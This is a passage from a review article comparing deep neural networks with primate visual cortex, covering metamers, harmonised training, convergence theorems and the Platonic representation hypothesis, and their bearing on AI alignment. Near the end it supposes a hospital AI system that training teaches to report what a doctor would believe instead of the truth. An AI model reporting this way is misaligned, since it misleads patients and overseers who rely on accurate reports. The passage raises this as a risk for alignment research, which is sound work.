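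Metamers made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. This was true of supervised and self-supervised networks, for both vision and hearing. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never entirely closed the gap between people and the network. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and the better they did, the better people tended to do. Much of what a late layer ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task.

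This is a serious problem for the strong claim. If a late layer had the same representation as IT, two images that produce the same activity in the layer should also produce the same activity in IT, and people should see the same object in both. The two images could still look different in detail, because people also have information from earlier areas.

Ordinary scores can easily miss the problem because natural photographs rarely differ in the ways that a metamer differs from its original. Feather and colleagues found that a network's scores on the usual brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. Its resistance to adversarial images didn't fully predict this either, so the metamers reveal a separate fault.

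### Training networks to look where people look

Researchers can also test which parts of an unaltered photograph a network uses. To find out which parts people use, Linsley and colleagues ran an online game, ClickMe, in which players teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts that matter. Different players highlighted much the same parts. The researchers compared the resulting maps with the network's gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects its decision.

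A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images came closest, accounting for about half of the variance in people's maps. Agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on features such as background textures and even watermarks.

"Harmonised" training tries to restore the agreement. It adds a term to the usual objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{naming penalty} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert P_i(g) - P_i(\phi) \big\rVert$$

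Here $g$ is the network's map for a picture, $\phi$ is people's map, and $P_i$ blurs a map to one of several levels of detail. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison between the maps counts. Blurring keeps the penalty small when a network relies on a dog's ear and players clicked slightly to one side of it. Before comparing the maps, the program puts them on the same scale and sets values below the average to zero.

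Linsley and colleagues trained six networks in this way on ImageNet, with people's maps for about 200,000 of the pictures. On average, the harmonised networks predicted the responses of neurons in IT face patches significantly better than the best of 135 ordinary networks did, in all three sets of recordings. This improvement is more informative than the networks' closer agreement with the maps they were trained on, because the training included no neural data and the recordings came from monkeys. It also suggests that architecture was not the main obstacle, since the six networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. But each monkey saw only 14 photographs, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of picture.

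Training in the other direction, from neurons to behaviour, has also had some success. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from IT in six macaques and trained networks to make their late layers more like these recordings while still naming objects. The more IT-like the networks became, the better they matched human behaviour. They also became more resistant to adversarial images. The benefits carried over to pictures in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings, so the networks seem to have learned something about the recorded objects rather than a general way of seeing.

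### How defenders of the networks reply

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) accept that current networks fail many of these experiments, but deny that this refutes neural networks as models of vision. Networks can approximate any mechanism, so they are better understood as a language for stating hypotheses. Each failure counts against a particular network and helps researchers build a better one. For example, the discovery of texture bias led to several training methods that reduce it. Golan and colleagues add that traditional psychological theories can't make predictions for arbitrary pictures, so nobody can test them as widely.

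They are right that no list of failures can refute every possible network. But this defence doesn't help the strong claim, which is the specific hypothesis that ordinary objectives, data and scale are enough to produce the brain's representation. If researchers have to add human importance maps or neural recordings to get human-like behaviour, that is evidence against the hypothesis, even though networks remain useful models.

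In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) dispute some of the evidence. They turned a 2022 experiment on how people perceive overall shape into a benchmark and found that some networks matched the human data to within the noise ceiling. They also point out that the study of same–different judgements did not test people, so it can't show that networks differ from them. They argue that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and propose adding the psychology experiments to Brain-Score. That would meet part of the objection if each experiment's score were reported separately and not only as part of an average.

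Networks also resemble people in some controlled experiments. *A deep new look at color* (De Vries, Flachot and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that was trained to recognise objects and divided colours into categories much as people do. A network trained to classify scenes did not, so these categories may come from learning about objects.

Several other replies blame the training. Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues (2023), in *For Human-Like Models, Train on Human-Like Tasks*, argue that a fair test requires networks trained on tasks more like those people face. Slagter (2023) points out that people actively explore their surroundings, whereas networks passively receive pictures. German and Jacobs (2023) blame training networks to tell categories apart, which they can often do from a patch of texture. They recommend networks that learn to generate pictures, because drawing a convincing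 camel requires representing its overall shape. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks use different strategies from people, and expect scale alone to widen the gap.

There is some evidence that the differences between networks and people come from how the networks are trained. *Ecological data and objectives align deep neural network representations with humans* reports that networks come closer to human vision when their data and objectives are more like the brain's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that training on larger and more varied datasets brought networks closer to people's judgements of which objects are similar. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on royal and sports-related objects, and the study concludes that scaling alone is unlikely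 to be enough to match human representations. However, the ResNet-50 that lost its preference for shape as soon as another feature was available suggests that changing the training pictures doesn't always change how a network learns next.

### What do current systems get wrong?

Most of the networks in this dispute date from before 2023, and de Vries and colleagues expected the networks' shortcomings to be mostly temporary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that can process both text and pictures. People can usually answer each of its 544 questions in about a minute, and 316 of the questions include a picture.

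The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people scored 91 per cent on the quarter of the questions they were given, so the best models are now at least as accurate as people on such questions. But people and models still find different questions difficult. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84 per cent) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 per cent), while the models averaged 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures and 83 per cent on vision. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 narrower kinds of question.

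Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed almost the same share to visual errors. The models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects.

More reasoning made the models more reliable, but it helped far less in vision than in mathematics and other text-based tasks. The researchers asked each question in four versions and measured the share of questions for which a model got every version right on every attempt. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, this share fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent in mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent in vision. The visual mistakes therefore seem to arise when the model takes in the picture.

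The exam makes the models look worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The gap is also closing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered every version of 90.2 per cent of the vision questions on every attempt, while the weakest model scored 4.1 per cent.

Most of the remaining errors are about where objects are or how many there are, and far fewer are about what they are. This resembles the older finding that networks neglect the relations between parts. These errors are only indirect evidence about IT, though, because people probably also use areas outside the ventral stream to count objects or follow an arrow.

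## Why might brains and networks converge, and what would that mean for AI alignment?

Networks and brains make different mistakes, but they share more features than chance would explain. One theory is that the difficulty of the task produces these similarities, and another is that the structure of the world does. The explanation matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some approaches depend on AI systems and people dividing the world into similar categories.

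### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose the contravariance principle, which says that the number of solutions falls as the difficulty of the task rises. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Task A is harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B.
2. The systems that can do A are then a subset of those that can do B, so there are usually fewer of them.
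3. When there are fewer possible solutions, any two systems that succeed are more likely to resemble each other in ways that matter for the task.
4. Recognising objects in natural scenes is probably very hard, and both primates and deep networks can do it, so they probably share important features.

For example, a huge variety of networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, including many that look nothing like a visual system. Far fewer could sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins also compare the principle to the evolution of fins, which appeared separately in several groups of animals and share features related to swimming.

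Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, which is fair for step 2 but not for step 3, because the solutions in a smaller set aren't always more alike. For example, there are 100 multiples of 10 up to 1,000 and only 20 multiples of 50, but the multiples of 50 are spread over almost the same range. A hard task could likewise rule out most designs and leave a few that have little in common. Cao and Yamins claim only that researchers should take deep similarities seriously when two systems both do something difficult, not that any task has a unique solution.

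The principle also fails if the brain's solution is a historical accident. Every primate might process images in a certain way because a common ancestor did, even though the task allowed other ways. A network trained on the same task could then find one of the others.

Cao and Yamins recommend networks just large enough for the task, because spare capacity allows different solutions. This makes the principle hard to use as an argument for scale, since a larger network may do harder tasks but also has more freedom in how it does them.

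### Turning the principle into theorems

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove versions of the principle for pairs of networks that solve the same task. They distinguish a loose match between two layers, where a linear formula turns one layer's activity into the other's, from a strict match, where units correspond one to one and differ only in scale.

They show that a loose match at two successive layers forces a strict match at the earlier one, for every unit that the task really uses. The reason is the threshold between layers. Suppose two units in network A receive inputs $a$ and $b$, while two units in network B receive $a+b$ and $a-b$. A linear formula converts either pair into the other. Both networks then set negative values to zero:

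| $a$, $b$ | Outputs of A | Outputs of B |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

B now gives the same outputs in both cases and A doesn't, so no formula can compute A's outputs from B's. If the layers still match after the threshold, the units must have corresponded before it. Yamins and Nayebi put a lower limit on how many do:

$$\text{share of matched units} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

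Here $d$ is the number of units in network A's layer, and $m$ is the fewest units that any network of the same general design would need in that layer to do the task equally well. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 700, at least 70 per cent of the layer's units must match. A harder task raises $m$.

They also show that a loose match at the last layer spreads backwards one layer at a time if the networks have no redundant units. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

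The guarantee assumes minimality in this sense, but nobody knows whether trained networks or brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that brains are, since redundant neurons would waste energy. Small mismatches can also grow from each layer to the one before it. If the error can double at each layer, the squared error in the formula can grow by a factor of 1,024 over five layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for real networks, so the guarantee could be too weak to be useful for deep ones.

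The theorems also require the loose match to work in both directions, because the formula must not lose information. Neural predictivity tests only how well the network predicts the neurons. Reverse predictivity, which tests how well the neurons predict the network's units, is often low. Unless it is low because too few neurons were recorded, the brain and the network don't meet the theorems' starting condition.

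Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, although their weights became more different.

### Are networks converging on one model of the world?

Contravariance is about systems that do the same task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a bolder claim, that networks trained on different tasks and even different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and large networks are supposedly working out what casts them. The argument has four steps:

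1. Each task and each training example rules out some representations, so a network that learns from more of them has fewer left. This is the contravariance principle again.
2. If there is a best representation, larger networks can get closer to it, whatever their design.
3. Several representations may still fit the data equally well, but deep networks tend to find simple ones, and larger networks do so more strongly.
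4. All the data come from the same world, so the representation that suits all of them is a model of that world.

Huh and colleagues also derive the result mathematically for an idealised world. Under certain conditions, a contrastive network learns features that satisfy

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The left side is the similarity between the network's features for $a$ and $b$. The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, leashes in 10 per cent, and both in 5 per cent. By chance, both would appear in 1 per cent, so the fraction is 5 and its logarithm is 1.61. A network trained on complete descriptions of the same scenes would be exposed to the same frequencies and would therefore learn the same similarity.

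The derivation only works if every kind of data preserves everything about the scene, but captions omit details. If people leave out the leash in half of the scenes with both a dog and a leash, because it seems too obvious to mention, captions mention a leash in 7.5 per cent of scenes and a dog and a leash together in 2.5 per cent. The logarithm falls to 1.20, and the language network learns a different similarity. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in their tests, more detailed captions made language and vision networks more similar.

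For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures the vision network rated most similar and the ten captions the language model rated most similar to its caption, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared pairs out of ten. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs used, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

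Shared training data could explain much of the agreement even if networks are not converging on a representation of reality. Large networks learn from overlapping collections of internet text and photographs, which reflect what people choose to write about and photograph. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and that available hardware favours certain designs.

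They also cite similarity to the brain, which weakens this objection because macaques don't learn to see from internet images. It doesn't remove the objection, because people also chose the test pictures, and the designers of the early convolutional networks based their layout on the visual cortex.

### How much of the agreement survives correction?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Layers with many units can score well above zero on a limited set of images even if their activity is pure noise. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance.

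To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the score. They took a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

Scores below the threshold become zero. If a narrow pair and a wide pair of networks both score 0.5, but their thresholds are 0.1 and 0.4, their corrected scores are 0.44 and 0.17.

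This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Better networks therefore seem to have more similar representations of which things are close to each other, but not of how far apart things are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

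The same problem could affect brain comparisons that use CKA, such as Shen and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks are more similar to the brain. Regression is less susceptible to it if researchers choose the layer first and then test it on new images.

The shared neighbours may also be weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. With 1,024 pictures, two networks might agree on a beagle's nearest neighbours just because both group dogs together, but with a million they would have to agree on which beagles are most alike. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report that agreement falls sharply on larger datasets unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion. It also falls when pictures and captions don't match one to one. They conclude that vision and language networks share coarse structure, but that there is no evidence of a single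 shared representation.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds shared relations across the whole representation, contrary to the view that agreement is only local. But it too finds that convergence weakens as the test becomes stricter about distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), what two networks share depends on which criteria of similarity they meet, and the Platonic hypothesis amounts to the strictest criterion, agreement on all distances.

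Another philosophical objection is that matching responses don't settle what units represent. Suppose a unit in each of two networks responds to both dogs and furry rugs. Their responses match perfectly, but either unit could represent dogs alone or dogs and rugs together. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a better account of what determines a representation's content, or it risks mistaking spurious correlations for shared content.

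### Are the features that networks share also the brain's?

If the task or the world causes convergence, the features that many networks share should also be the ones they share with the brain. Chen and Bonner's comparison with human fMRI supports this prediction, because the patterns of activity that recurred across networks were also the most brain-like. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* tested the same prediction on macaque IT and examined what the shared features are.

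For each of 162 networks, the researchers measured how similar the network's representations were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score, and one might score animals high and everything else low. The researchers then looked for each dimension's closest counterpart in every other network. A dimension's universality is how well it matches these counterparts on average. The highest universality was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every network has the dimension.

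People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest scores on each of about a thousand representative dimensions. They found no common theme for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed.

The more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. It was also slightly better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42 per cent correct against 37, where guessing gives 33). Eight out of nine networks became more universal when trained to match human similarity judgements, which suggests the link isn't a coincidence.

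Some of the results fit the Platonic hypothesis badly. A network's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08), although larger and more capable networks should share more if they are converging. Universal dimensions also contributed no more to a network's overall pattern of similarities than idiosyncratic ones. The researchers caution that their networks are mostly built for tasks people find useful and the photographs show everyday objects.

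In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that vision networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more similar to both the human brain and the most accurate network. These two similarities were also correlated. The researchers measured similarity by using regression to predict human fMRI responses from the networks, and one network's features from another's. The link between accuracy and similarity to the most accurate network is not very surprising, since networks that do equally well on the same test may have learned much the same things. The link with the brain is more informative, because the researchers chose that network without using brain data.

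All three measures were higher in networks with a low local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the representation varies around a typical image. The dimension is 2 if doubling the distance from an image takes in four times as many neighbours, and 3 if it takes in eight times as many. Larger networks and more training data lowered the dimension, as expected from the simplicity argument.

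This seems to contradict Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that high-dimensional networks predicted the brain better. However, they measured the spread of activity across all images, whereas Yu and colleagues found that only the dimension near each image was strongly related to similarity and accuracy. Both findings are correlational, so neither study shows that changing the dimension would make a network more brain-like.

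The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that vision and language networks will resemble the same parts of the brain. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models*, compared both kinds of network with fMRI from eight people who looked at natural scenes. Vision networks best matched the regions where people's responses were most alike, and this similarity between people accounted for 94 per cent of the variation across regions in how well the networks matched. Part of that may reflect recording quality, since a noisy region will score low on both comparisons.

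Language models given captions of the same scenes matched only one group of regions well, a group on the side of the brain that processes motion and social information. They scored near or below zero in early visual cortex and the ventral areas. The similarity between the ventral stream and vision networks therefore seems to be specifically visual, at least when measured by RSA.

### Why AI alignment researchers cite this work

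Ontology identification is the problem of finding human concepts in an AI system's ontology, the set of things and categories that make up its model of the world. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to keep patients healthy. If nothing in the system's model corresponds to health as people understand it, training may teach the system to pursue something related instead, such as normal test results. If AI systems and people converge on similar concepts, researchers can expect to find a concept of health in the model and use it to specify the goal.

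The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, goes further and proposes that the world breaks down into summaries that almost any capable learner would find useful. For instance, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict what a gas will do, and the positions of the individual molecules hardly matter. A very different kind of mind would have the same reason to use temperature. If this also holds for trees, people and promises, AI systems should learn those concepts whatever their design.

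Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, has a similar hypothesis, called universality. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different networks learn similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of connected units that computes one feature from others. If they are right, what researchers learn about one network will help them understand others.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence on how similar separately trained networks become. Such networks often develop groups of units with overlapping functions. Researchers have joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a single linear layer, and the combined network still worked well. Many vision networks also share "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same things in each network. Networks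 trained with labels and those trained without them are very similar in their middle layers but differ in their last ones. Most of this evidence is about features. The combined network reveals little about circuits, because it can work even if the two original networks compute the same features in different ways.

Partial overlap between brains and networks could be enough for ontology identification, because a concept only has to be somewhere in the network in a form that researchers can read. The usual one-way regression is a reasonable test of that, since a network's extra features don't stop anyone from reading the shared ones. To support the natural abstraction hypothesis, researchers would also have to show that the structure of the world caused the overlap, rather than similar architectures or training data that people had selected.

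### How much weight should the brain evidence get?

Sceptical AI alignment researchers think the neuroscience provides only weak evidence of convergence, and that nobody should base a major decision about alignment on this evidence. Most of the evidence consists of correlations, which don't establish that brains and networks work in the same way, and the result can change with the measure of similarity. Experiments that use networks to design images for particular neurons are stronger evidence, because fewer models would pass such a test by accident.

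Flexible scoring alone doesn't explain why training brings networks closer to IT, why images designed with a network can control activity at chosen sites in V4, or why the universal dimensions, which the researchers identified without neural data, predicted IT better than the other dimensions did. These findings are a reason to give the evidence more weight.

Both views are reasonable because they concern different claims. There is fairly strong evidence that networks and the visual cortex share some features, but weak evidence that their whole representations are converging.

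### Visual features, abstract concepts and values

People discussing convergence often treat three separate claims as one: that AI systems and humans share visual features, that they share abstract concepts, and that they share values. The visual cortex studies mainly address visual features, such as outlines, textures and the appearance of animals or tools.

The universal dimensions come closest to abstract concepts because many of them group related objects that look different, though these are still kinds of visible object. A monkey's IT responses to a chair shown for a tenth of a second can't show whether an AI system has the human concept of consent or fairness. There is also less reason to expect convergence on such concepts, because they depend on human institutions and leave few consistent traces in pictures. Huh and colleagues make a similar point when they ask how an image could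 convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Studies of language models and the brain's language areas would be more relevant than recordings from the ventral stream.

None of the studies address shared values. A system can represent what people want without being disposed to act on it, just as a successful fraudster understands what the victim hopes for. If convergence holds, researchers will find it easier to describe a goal to an AI system and check whether it has understood, but they would still have to make the system pursue that goal.

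Human-like concepts could even make it easier for an AI system to learn to report what people would believe rather than what is true, because a system that models people well will represent both. If human raters reward the hospital's system for reporting that a patient is healthy, training could tie its reports to "a doctor would judge this patient healthy" instead of "this patient is healthy". Both are human concepts, and the reports would differ only when the doctor is wrong.

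The features that networks don't share with the brain also matter for alignment, because a researcher who finds a human concept inside an AI system still doesn't know whether the system's decisions depend on that concept or on a feature people have no word for.
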